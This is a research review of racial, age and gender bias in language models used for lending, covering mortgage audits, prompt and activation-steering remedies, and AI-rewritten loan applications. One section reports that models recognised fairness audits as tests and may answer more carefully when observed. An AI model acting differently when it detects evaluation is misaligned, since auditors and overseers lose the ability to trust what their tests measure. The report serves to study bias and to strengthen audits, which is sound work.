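The researchers also gave GPT-4 Turbo applications that labeled the applicant "Asian" or "Hispanic", and applications that didn't mention race. This table shows how each label changed the recommendation compared with leaving race out.

| Label | Approval (percentage points) | Interest rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| White | +0.8 | −5 |
| Asian | −0.1 (not significant) | −6 |
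| Hispanic | −1.2 | +12 |
| Black | −7.7 | +30 |

Most of the gap between Black and White applicants is therefore a penalty for the label "Black" and not a bonus for "White".

In separate tests, the researchers replaced race with age or gender. GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and recommended interest rates 17 basis points higher for them. Its recommendations did not differ significantly between men and women.

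Lenders are unlikely to put an applicant's race in the prompt, but they might well include a name or an address. The researchers therefore replaced the line stating race with names that more than 80% of respondents to an earlier survey had perceived as Black, or as White. Applicants with Black names had approval rates 1.3 percentage points lower and interest rates 10 basis points higher than applicants with White names. Both gaps were less than a third of the gaps when the prompt stated race.

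In each state, the researchers compared the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents, among those with more than 50,000 people. The same application received an interest rate 6 basis points higher in the city with the larger share, with no significant difference in approvals. City is a weak signal of race in many states. In twelve states, the two cities' shares differed by less than 5 percentage points, while in Georgia the comparison was between Stonecrest (92% Black) and Alpharetta (10% Black).

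Names and cities can carry information besides race. A model might associate a city with falling house prices or a name with a lower income, and these associations could affect its recommendation even though the application stated the income and the property's value. These two tests show that names and cities affect the recommendation, but they are weaker evidence that race is the reason.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2024) ran five open models from mid-2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants, indicating race either directly or through the applicant's university. When race was stated, the average interest rate was 5 to 32 basis points higher for Black applicants, depending on the model. When the file named either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, the gap was 1 to 16 basis points. Brigham Young is overwhelmingly Mormon,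 so this comparison mixes race with religion.

Cook and Kazinnik also found that, when race was stated, between 17% and 42% of applicants received different rates in their two versions. The rest received the same rate in both, which brought the average differences closer to zero.

### Whether higher risk could explain the higher rates

A model might charge Black borrowers more because they really are more likely to miss payments. This would still be disparate treatment, but it would make the model's predictions more accurate. Economists check for this with an outcome test, which compares what each group pays with how reliably it repays. Coots and colleagues did much the same for personal loans.

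Bowen and colleagues ran this test on a different set of 1,000 mortgages, all issued in 2022. They matched the public records to data from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, to get the borrowers' real credit scores and payment histories. About 10% of the borrowers had fallen at least 30 days behind on payments by September 2024.

GPT-4 Turbo had some ability to judge risk. Without being told anyone's race, it recommended higher rates for the borrowers who later fell behind, and its rates predicted missed payments better than the lenders' pricing did. But most of this apparent skill came from the credit scores in the prompt. Once the researchers accounted for those scores, its rates no longer had a significant relationship with missed payments.

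The next table compares Black and White borrowers, first overall and then after adjusting for credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio.

| Black borrowers compared with White borrowers | Overall | Adjusted for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share falling behind on payments | +1.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Rate charged by real lenders | +15 basis points | +3 basis points |
| GPT-4 Turbo's rate, race withheld | +30 basis points | +6 basis points |
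| GPT-4 Turbo's rate, race stated | +68 basis points | +43 basis points |

Neither difference in missed payments is statistically significant. The only significant adjusted gap in interest rates is the 43 basis points found when race is stated. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 Turbo's response to race is unlikely to maximise a lender's profits.

This conclusion is plausible, but the data support it only modestly. The margins of error imply that the sample had fewer than 100 Black borrowers. After adjustment, their true rate of missed payments could have been anywhere from about 11 percentage points lower than White borrowers' to 6 points higher. GPT-4 Turbo added about 46 basis points for a drop in credit score that went with 7 points more missed payments. By that standard, the extra charge of 43 basis points would be justified if Black borrowers' rate were about 6.5 points higher, which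 is just outside that range.

The sample also contains only loans that real lenders had approved, so it provides no evidence about applicants they rejected. Missing a payment in the first two years or so is not the same as causing the lender a loss.

### Withholding race

The simplest remedy is to leave race out of the prompt. In the outcome test, this reduced the risk-adjusted gap from 43 basis points to 6. It also guarantees the lender that recommendations don't depend on a race label, because the model never receives one.

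The guarantee covers only that line, and other details can still act as proxies. A lender doesn't need names or universities to assess a loan, so it can delete them, but location is harder to remove because it affects a property's value.

Removing race also does not close the overall gap of 30 basis points, which comes mostly from differences in credit scores. An audit study can't detect this gap, and whether it is lawful is a question of disparate impact. To measure the gap, the lender has to keep a record of applicants' race that the model can't access.

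### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues also tested a remedy that left race in the prompt. They added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared at every credit score. Its interest rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14, and the extra penalty for Black applicants with low scores also shrank.

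The sentence also lowered the average rate recommended for White applicants by 11 basis points. A lender that added it to reduce discrimination would therefore also cut rates for everyone.

A more legalistic instruction did worse. The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to comply with the "Fair Lending Act" and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. This cut the approval gap by about 70% and the interest rate gap by about 30%, but largely by treating White applicants worse. Their approval rate fell by 4.2 points, while Black applicants' rose by only 1.9. Interest rates rose by 18 basis points for White applicants and about 8 for Black applicants, so a lender that looked only at the gaps would see progress even though both groups were charged more.

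An instruction can't guarantee equal treatment the way deleting a line can. It is more text for the model to process, so a lender has to measure its effect. Bowen and colleagues measured it for one model, with race stated outright. They did not test whether the same sentence works on the other seven models, or when a name or city is the only signal. The approval gap also grew by 5 points in three months without any change to the prompt, so a lender would have to keep repeating the test. Azime and colleagues found that even changing the layout of the file can change how a model treats different groups.

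The average gap can also be zero even when the label changes individual applicants' results. A model could reject some applicants only when they are labeled Black and the same number only when they are labeled White. A lender can check for this by counting the applicants whose result changes with the label, as Cook and Kazinnik did.

Cook and Kazinnik worry that an instruction may hide bias without removing it. They found that race produces a strong signal in a model's internal activity, and *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examines how such signals can persist in a model whose decisions look fair. A hidden signal harms applicants only if it leads to unequal decisions in some situation the lender uses, such as when the prompt or the type of application changes.

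Small changes in wording can also make bias worse. In one of Cook and Kazinnik's experiments, Mistral was given only an applicant's race and credit score. It charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants when the prompt described it as a White loan officer, and 37 basis points less when the prompt described it as a Black loan officer. With a fuller application, it charged Black applicants more under both prompts, by 14 basis points as a White loan officer and 7 as a Black one.

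### Changing the model's internal activity

Cook and Kazinnik's own remedy changes the model's internal activity. They gave the model many pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "White" and recorded the difference in its internal activity at each layer. From these differences, they extracted a pattern that represents race, called a control vector. Adding or subtracting a small multiple of this pattern while the model processes an application changes how much race affects the answer.

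This cut the average difference in interest rates by about a third across the tests, and by about 70% in the best cases. For Llama 3.1 70B with a full application and race stated, the difference fell from 32 to 10 basis points. But in every test, some applicants still received different rates under the two labels.

The method has practical problems for a lender. It requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. The researchers also chose the strength of the adjustment using the same applicants on whom they measured the improvement, so it might work less well on new ones. Most importantly, they adjusted the model for only one racial group at a time. A lender that copied this would have to know each applicant's race and process applications differently because of it, which looks a lot like the disparate treatment the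 lender was trying to avoid.

### Default predictions from 2025 models

A later test, *FINTRUST*, covers newer models but is harder to interpret. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models descriptions of customers from a German credit dataset and asked whether each customer was likely to default. They then varied details such as age, gender and race, and recorded whether the yes-or-no answer changed.

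| Model | Correct predictions | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | 69% | 9% |
| DianJin-R1 | 70% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 55% |
| o4-mini | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 66% |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 | 56% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 95% |

Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, two small models specialised for finance, look both the fairest and the most accurate, but they may have done well largely by giving most customers the same answer. In the original German dataset, 70% of borrowers repaid, so a model that always predicted repayment would be right about 70% of the time and would give the same answer whatever the customer's group label. Most of the other models were right only about half the time.

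Some of the changes may also have been random. The researchers set the temperature to 0.8 where they could, so a model could give different answers to the same question. They report no test of how often this happened. They also don't report which groups the changes favoured, so a figure such as GPT-4.1's 28% can't be compared with the gaps in the mortgage audit. The figure shows that the predictions were unstable, but not that they were worse for women, older people or any racial group.

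The results only partly fit Hu and colleagues' suggestion that models trained to reason at length before answering do worse because they dwell on personal details. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, changed their answers more often than GPT-4.1. But Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, which changed their answers least, are also reasoning models, and Llama 4 Maverick, which changed its answers most, is not.

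Newer audits that vary only the applicant's name have had different results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that the name had no significant effect in any of 36 planned comparisons across five models.

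## Why audits of newer models reach different verdicts

The five models that Vohra and Ravikiran audited in September 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are about two years newer than the ones in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage audit. Vohra and Ravikiran also asked different questions, signalled race differently and measured different answers. Any of these choices can change the result, so a different verdict doesn't by itself show that developers have fixed the problem.

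Vohra and Ravikiran started with 36 profiles without names, 12 each for hiring, consumer credit and medical triage. They paired each profile with 40 names, five for each combination of sex and race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). The models judged the applications in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four applications. Including side experiments, the audit used 40,726 requests.

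The three formats respond to a finding about charitable giving. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated one request at a time, requests with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names. When they ranked requests side by side, requests with Asian names placed 0.067 positions lower than those with White names, and Black names made no significant difference. If the format can change whether a model favors or penalizes names from minority groups, two careful audits of the same model could disagree.

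Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. But they let the models give tied ranks, so the reversal might still appear when a model has to rank every applicant without ties.

### What "no significant effect" means after 36 tests

The 36 planned comparisons cover every combination of three fields, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's). Researchers usually call a gap significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, is below 5%. With 36 independent tests and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^36, or 84%.

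A multiple-testing correction sets a stricter standard, and none of the 36 gaps met it. Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k / 36, and keeps every result up to the largest k that passes. For only one gap to pass, its p-value must be at most 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014.

The correction prevents false alarms but misses some real gaps, and it may have missed one in lending. Credit applications with Black names received ratings 0.045 points higher than the same applications with White names. The p-value works out at between 0.002 and 0.003, which would be convincing if this had been the only test. If the gap is real, it favours Black applicants, the opposite of what Bowen and colleagues found. It is also tiny, equal to one extra point for about one application in 22.

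Comparing several groups at once can also make random variation look like bias. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used. In an early draft, the researchers compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same request. The gap was 2.4 times as large, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws is on average about 2.25 times that of two, so most of the apparent disparity came from comparing six values with two. After they corrected this, none of their lending tests, on a Claude Haiku model and Llama 3.1 8B, found a significant effect of the applicant's group.

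### What the lending result rules out

A study may find no significant gap because none exists or because the study is too imprecise to detect one. To check their method's precision, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. Lukk reported a ranking penalty of 0.067, which is within the range this method could not detect.

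A stronger check is an equivalence test, in which researchers choose in advance a gap large enough to matter and test whether the data exclude it. Vohra and Ravikiran chose the gaps Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions, and calculated a 90% interval around each estimate. The end of that interval farther from zero is the equivalence bound, the largest gap still consistent with the data.

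| | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gap, Black minus White names (points) | +0.047 | +0.045 | +0.003 |
| 95% interval | 0.002 to 0.092 | 0.016 to 0.074 | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Smallest ranking gap the test would detect 80% of the time (positions) | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.232 |

In hiring, the bound was 0.084 for ratings, just inside the limit. The first ranking test was too imprecise, so the researchers added 12,000 places in the rankings, which brought the bound down to 0.052. Because they decided to do this after seeing the first result, they reported it separately.

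For lending, the same calculation gives a bound of about 0.070 rating points. The data therefore rule out a rating advantage for Black names as large as the published one, but they don't rule out a ranking penalty. A penalty of 0.067 positions would move an applicant down one place in every 15 rankings, and the lending test could reliably detect only penalties about twice that size or larger.

These limits come from charitable giving, so a gap within them could still matter to a borrower. The newer audit also did not test interest rate recommendations, so a model could pass all 36 of its tests and still recommend higher rates for some borrowers. In the mortgage audit, even the models that approved almost everyone recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

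### When a model recognises the test

Models may give unusually careful answers when a request is obviously an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races, the models gave all four the same rank every time. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its request and asked what the request was for. The models identified it as a fairness test 100% of the time when choosing from a list and 89% when answering in their own words.

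Lukk saw something similar when models divided $10,000 among people asking for help. Nearly all the models split the money equally when the requests differed only in the names. In a disguised version, where the stories also differed, the typical model split it equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White names and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious version as a test, but also notes that an equal split is the right answer when the requests are identical.

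Other results weaken the case that models were hiding a racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran also gave models four applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, and the models tied those too. But the models called these fairness tests just as often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognising a test from that of seeing otherwise identical applications. Lukk's $121 is an average of the size of gaps in either direction, so random variation keeps it above zero even without bias. That variation can be larger when the stories differ, so some of the increase from $36 may be noise.

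How often models appear to recognize a fairness test depends on how researchers ask. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list 70% of the time, and 74% of the time when the rankings had no racial contrast. When models answered in their own words, they mentioned a fairness test in only 2% and 5% of these cases, respectively, so the list probably prompted the answer.

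Most lending audits send one application at a time, and the models never described such requests in their own words as fairness tests. That is reassuring for audits that use names, but a line stating the applicant's race could make the test much easier to recognise.

The order of applications affected their ranking about as much as any signal of race or sex in them. The application listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of any group was 0.049. The difference between the two is not statistically significant, so position may not matter more than group. But order could still create an unintended racial gap if a lender's files arrived in a sequence related to race, such as by branch or postcode. Shuffling the files before each ranking would prevent this.

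### Newer models and more realistic tasks

Some of the disagreement between audits seems to come from changes in the models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, selected White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White applicants, and seven favoured Black applicants even after correction for multiple tests. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, at 3.01 points.

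A model's age can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo still treated applicants with Black names worse in the 2024 mortgage audit. Hiring and lending may bring out different associations, and the amount of detail in the prompt can also matter. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet screened résumés with simple prompts. When the researchers added details such as the company's culture or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt included an instruction against bias.

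Vohra and Ravikiran used very short prompts. Their results may not carry over to the prompts a lender would use, which might include its credit policy, its target default rate and several pages of documents.

### Why names and labels give different answers

Auditors often treat a name, a stated race and a dialect as interchangeable signals of the same group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 questions about health, salaries and legal rights whose correct answers did not depend on race. They signalled the user's race in four ways: a note stating it, a note giving a first name, a question rewritten in African American English, or an earlier conversation with a person of that race.

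The way a user's race was signaled affected the answers more than which race was signaled. The researchers measured how each signal changed a model's answers across all the questions. These changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of signal, but only about 0.66 between different types of signal for the same race.

The choice of signal could even change which race the model appeared to favour. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least one signal showed a clear advantage for Black users and another showed a clear disadvantage. An auditor using only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals about 32% of the time.

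Audits reach different verdicts partly because some signals give the model very little information about race. The researchers asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. This table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the signal was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 99% | 99% |
| African American English | 15% | 10% |
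| First name (three lists of names) | 5–11% | 9–36% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

A model asked to guess a person's race may decline, so its answer is only a rough guide to what affects its other answers. But the race the models inferred predicted their advice better than the race the researchers meant to signal.

The other reason is that signals of race also convey other information. A name can suggest social class, dialect changes the grammar and formality of a request, and an earlier conversation adds a topic. OLMo never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. It may have been responding to the wording alone. The harm to an applicant would be the same whether or not the model inferred their race.

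This helps explain the results in lending. Bowen and colleagues found that gaps were less than a third as large when names signaled race as when race was stated, as expected if names often fail to convey race. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, so their result is relevant to a lender that leaves names in its files, but it is weak evidence about a model that reads an applicant's own letter or is told the applicant's race.

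A weak signal of race can still activate the part of a model that represents race. Cook and Kazinnik found that naming an applicant's university activated the same layers as stating the applicant's race. An audit of decisions alone would not detect this activation unless it changed a decision.

### Equal approvals, different internal states

Tripathy and Buckmann, two researchers at the Bank of England, looked inside a model that appeared fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (May 2026), they gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model had to answer A to approve or B to deny.

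Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 approved only under the White name and 10 only under the Black name. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, which excludes a gap as large as the 1.3 points that names produced in GPT-4 Turbo. Gemma's confidence in its decisions was also equal for both groups.

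The researchers then examined the model's internal state. A language model processes text through a series of layers, 48 in Gemma's case, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next one uses. Let h be this list at layer l, at the point where the model is about to answer. For N pairs of applications, the mean difference vector is

μ(l) = (1/N) × Σ [h(l, Black name) − h(l, White name)].

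Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair and keeps the part that is consistent. For example, if the lists had just two numbers, and the differences in two pairs were (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average would be (1, 0).

The vector's length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Other numbers in the internal state grew too, and the vector was about 1% of the size of the whole state both in the middle of the model and near the vector's peak. When Tripathy and Buckmann compared names from the same racial group, the difference was much smaller, even after adjusting for the size of the state. So the model's internal state contains information that distinguishes the two sets of names, whether about race itself or something associated with it, such as class.

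To test whether this information could affect decisions, they added a multiple of the vector to the internal state, as Cook and Kazinnik did with their control vector:

new h = h + a × μ.

This method, called activation steering, moves the state towards the average for Black names when a is positive and towards the average for White names when a is negative. The researchers tried values of a from −40 to 40 on 100 pairs of applications.

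Before steering, Gemma approved 32 of the applications with White names. Moving their activations in layers 18 to 24 far enough towards the average for applications with Black names turned almost all these approvals into denials. Moving the activations of approved applications with Black names towards the White average had little effect, and steering in either direction turned few denials into approvals.

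Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B also made decisions that differed little between the two sets of names, but steering showed the opposite asymmetry, with the most effect on applications with Black names. This makes it hard to interpret the vector as a prejudice against Black applicants that all models learn. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, stopped giving coherent answers when steered, so its results provide little evidence either way.

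### Whether the hidden difference matters in ordinary use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives the usual argument for steering: if moving the state in one direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the information represented there influences the behaviour. One objection is that no real application moves the state by 40 times the normal difference between names. The normal difference is present in all 1,500 pairs and left nearly every decision unchanged.

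Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, provide the best evidence for this objection. They steered two models on simple language tasks, such as translating words from English to Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that normally occurs inside the models. When reduced to the normal size, the vectors had almost no effect. A large vector can therefore change an answer without reproducing what the model normally does.

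They also tried equally large pushes in other directions. One model responded mainly to the intended direction. The other responded at least as strongly to three alternatives, including a vector built for a different task, though much less to a random direction. Tripathy and Buckmann's same-race comparison doesn't fully address this problem because its vectors were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push.

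*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) gives more reason to take internal signals seriously. The researchers changed models' internal representations only within the range seen on ordinary text. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 applicants from a German credit dataset. Changing the stated gender altered its predictions of bad credit by less than 1%, while changing its internal representation of gender altered them by about 5%, to men's disadvantage. When the researchers gave models text with stronger indirect hints of gender, the gaps in ordinary tests moved towards the internal estimates, so in this case the internal test had indicated a bias that a simple label test missed.

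Karvonen and Marks moved models' internal signals for race and gender to a neutral midpoint while the models judged résumés, the reverse of adding a large artificial signal. Gaps that appeared under realistic prompts usually fell below 1%, which suggests that these signals had been contributing to the models' decisions. The experiment covered hiring, and models whose decisions were already unequal.

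Tripathy and Buckmann's findings are best seen as a reason to test Gemma more widely, though they do not show that it discriminates against mortgage applicants. The 1,500 short applications with 30 names are a small part of what a lender's model might process, and the internal difference could matter more with longer files or stronger signals.

### What a sound lending audit would contain

A lender should audit the system it uses, with the same prompt and file format, on a sample of its own applications. The audit should cover every answer that affects the borrower, including the interest rate and loan amount. If the system ranks applicants, the auditor should vary the order in which applications are presented and test both identical applications and ones of different quality.

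Audits should use the signals the model will see, which for most lenders are names, addresses and the wording of letters. The auditor should report the result for each signal separately, because an average could hide a penalty for dialect when results are equal across names. Rewriting a letter in another dialect can also change its clarity or tone, so people should check that both versions contain the same financial information.

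The auditor should decide before testing how large a gap would be unacceptable, then use enough applications to exclude it. If a name changes the decision in a share s of n matched pairs, and the overall gap is small, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s / n).

For Gemma, 1.5% of decisions changed (s) across 1,500 pairs (n), which gives a margin of 0.6 percentage points. If 10% of decisions changed, the auditor would need about 10,000 pairs for the same precision. Reusing a few profiles or names many times adds less information than this formula implies.

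Sending some requests more than once would show how much the answers vary by chance. Planting a disparity of the size that matters would show whether the audit can detect it. The auditor should also list every comparison in advance and correct for their number, but still report the size and uncertainty of gaps that are not statistically significant after the correction.

Matched applications test only whether the group signal changes the model's answer. The lender needs records of real decisions and repayments by group for the other measures of fairness. If the lender uses an open model, it can also examine the model's internal state to find signals worth testing.

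Tripathy and Buckmann also found that someone can deliberately reintroduce bias into a model whose decisions had been equal. The lender should therefore control who can change the system, and should repeat the audit after any change.

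## What happens when borrowers and complainants write with a language model

Borrowers and bank customers can use a language model to correct the errors in a loan request or complaint and make it more formal, which helps people who write poorly. This also makes the texts more alike, so the person deciding may learn less from them.

### Why better writing can tell a lender less

Writing a careful loan request used to take time and skill. If careful writers were also more likely to repay, their writing was what economists call a signal, and it could help lenders predict repayment even when they couldn't check the claims. In an invented example, half of a lender's applicants write carefully and 10% of them default, while the other half write carelessly and 30% default. The lender can tell the two groups apart by reading their requests. If a chatbot rewrites every request, all the applicants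 look careful and the lender knows only the average default risk, 20%.

Something similar happened in online hiring after Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the tool matched letters more closely to the job advertisement, especially for workers whose earlier letters had matched poorly. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the advertisement and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, so people who wrote well unaided lost some of their advantage. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

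Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which applications no longer reveal anything about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers could learn little from workers' visible characteristics, which explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Lenders have credit records, so losing the information in applicants' writing should matter less in lending.

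### Rewriting old loan requests

In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2024, results updated January 2026), Cong, Guo and colleagues simulated the effect on loans. They used 231,144 requests that borrowers posted between April 2007 and October 2008 on Prosper, a US site where individuals lent to one another. Each request combined financial data with a description in the borrower's own words. Lenders funded 8.4% of the requests, and 35% of those loans defaulted.

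The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite the descriptions. They prompted it to act as an experienced lending practitioner, improve the clarity, make the reason for the loan compelling and make the borrower sound trustworthy. The average description grew from 196 words to 231, and spelling and grammar errors fell from 11 to 4 per 100 words. The new versions were also harder to read. By the paper's index, the years of education a reader needs rose from 10.6 to 15.7, which the paper reports as a 49% gain in "readability".

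Some of the changes went beyond style. One borrower had written only "Monthly net income: $ 3,700". In the new version, this income was "commendable" and allowed for "ample liquidity", which the borrower had never claimed. Guttman-Kenney (2025), in *Discussion of “Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age”*, warns that rewriting can change the meaning by accident and that borrowers could also use it for fraud.

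People preferred the rewritten versions when they didn't know which ones ChatGPT had produced. On a scale of 1 to 10, rewriting raised perceived quality by 2.3 points and willingness to lend by 1.5 points. Only ten people took part, according to Cong and colleagues' slides from May 2026.

### What lenders lose and how much they recover

The researchers could not ask the lenders of 2007 to decide again, so they trained a substitute model that uses both the description and the financial data to predict whether a borrower will repay. Repayment records exist only for funded loans, which were probably safer than the rest. To correct for this, the researchers first modelled which requests lenders funded, then used the result to adjust the repayment predictions.

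The simulated lender ranks loans by expected profit. For a $100 loan that would earn interest I, with a probability of default P, this is

(1 − P) × I + P × (0.25 × I − 75).

The formula assumes that the lender recovers a quarter of the principal and interest after a default. If the interest, I, is $30, a loan with a 10% risk of default has an expected profit of $20.25, and one with a 30% risk has an expected profit of only $0.75. The lender invests in the 1,000 loans with the highest expected profit.

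The next table compares three situations. In the second, borrowers use ChatGPT but the lender judges descriptions as before. In the third, the researchers retrain the lender on rewritten descriptions. A false positive is a borrower whom the lender expects to repay but who defaults, and a false negative is one whom the lender expects to default but who repays.

| | Original text | Rewritten text, same lender | Rewritten text, retrained lender |
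|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return on investment | 23.9% | 14.5% | 20.6% |
| False positive rate | 6.8% | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| False negative rate | 21.7% | 18.9% | 19.9% |
| AUC | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.750 |
| Return for a model that copies the 2007–08 lenders | 6.2% | 5.2% | 2.1% |

With financial data alone, the best return was 14.4%. The original descriptions added 9.5 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when ChatGPT rewrote the descriptions and the lender didn't retrain its model. The false positive rate also rose by 8.31 points. Retraining recovered about two-thirds of the lost return.

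Cong and colleagues attribute the recovery to the lender relying more on financial data, which rose from 84% to 88% of the importance in its predictions. This may be only part of the explanation, because the retrained lender earned 6.2 points more than the best model that used no text. The rewritten descriptions probably still contained useful information.

The direction of these effects is more convincing than their size. Adding the original text raised the AUC only from 0.741 to 0.750. The return can change much more because it depends on just 1,000 loans, but it is partly guesswork, because the researchers used another model to predict the outcomes of loans that lenders had refused. Conventional classifiers gained much less from the text, between 1.0 and 4.8 points of return.

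The last row of the table is also a reason for caution about the headline figures. No lender in 2007 had a model that could earn 23.9%. A model trained to copy the funding decisions people actually made returned only 6.2%, and retraining it on rewritten text lowered that return. The paper concludes that adapting roughly restores efficiency for such lenders, but these figures show the opposite. Retraining did help the lender whose model learned from repayments.

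### Borrowers with good and bad credit

If lenders do not adapt, rewriting raises approval rates by as much as 6.52 percentage points for some groups of borrowers. The paper does not identify these groups, but it reports that nearly everyone gains from using ChatGPT and that borrowers with high credit scores gain the most.

One possible reason is that borrowers with good credit had put less effort into their descriptions. The slides report that they wrote worse than other borrowers, judging by how much ChatGPT changed their text. Their descriptions were also more varied. Rewriting made descriptions more alike in every credit grade, especially among borrowers with good credit.

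Borrowers with poor credit have more to lose if lenders stop trusting descriptions. In the original data, the link between a longer description and getting funded was more than twice as strong for them as for borrowers with high scores. A reliable borrower with a bad credit record could once use the description to stand out, but ChatGPT now improves the writing of less reliable applicants too.

Most of the gain in approvals disappears once lenders adapt. The retrained lender gives most requests a slightly lower chance of funding than they had before anyone used ChatGPT. But a borrower who doesn't use it does even worse, so everyone uses it if it costs nothing. Lenders bear most of the loss in the simulation because they fund more people who default. Real lenders might charge higher interest rates, which would pass some of the loss on to borrowers.

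### How far the simulation applies today

Prosper no longer asks borrowers for a description. Guttman-Kenney notes that since about 2010 they have chosen the loan's purpose from a list, and asks whether other lenders still use text written by borrowers. The result matters most where they do, as in some small-business lending, though loan officers, not borrowers, wrote the notes in the Chinese study described earlier.

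The simulation also gives ChatGPT to borrowers without letting lenders learn anything from who chooses to use it. As Guttman-Kenney points out, that choice could be informative. Users might be more capable than other borrowers or have more to hide.

Human readers may react differently from the simulated lender. In another *Discussion of “Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age”*, Hwang (2026) observes that people often prefer AI-written text until they suspect AI wrote it, and then trust it less. But readers may be slow to suspect this. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their messages, despite the wide use of generative AI.

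### Complaints to the US consumer bureau

The best evidence from real financial decisions concerns complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, forwards complaints to financial firms and publishes many of them with their outcomes. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024.

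The researchers ran each complaint through a commercial program that estimates the probability that AI helped write it. They counted a complaint as AI-assisted only if the score was at least 99%, and as human-written if it was 5% or less. A second program's results matched the first's 94.1% of the time. The share of AI-assisted complaints was close to zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and reached 9.8% by March 2024.

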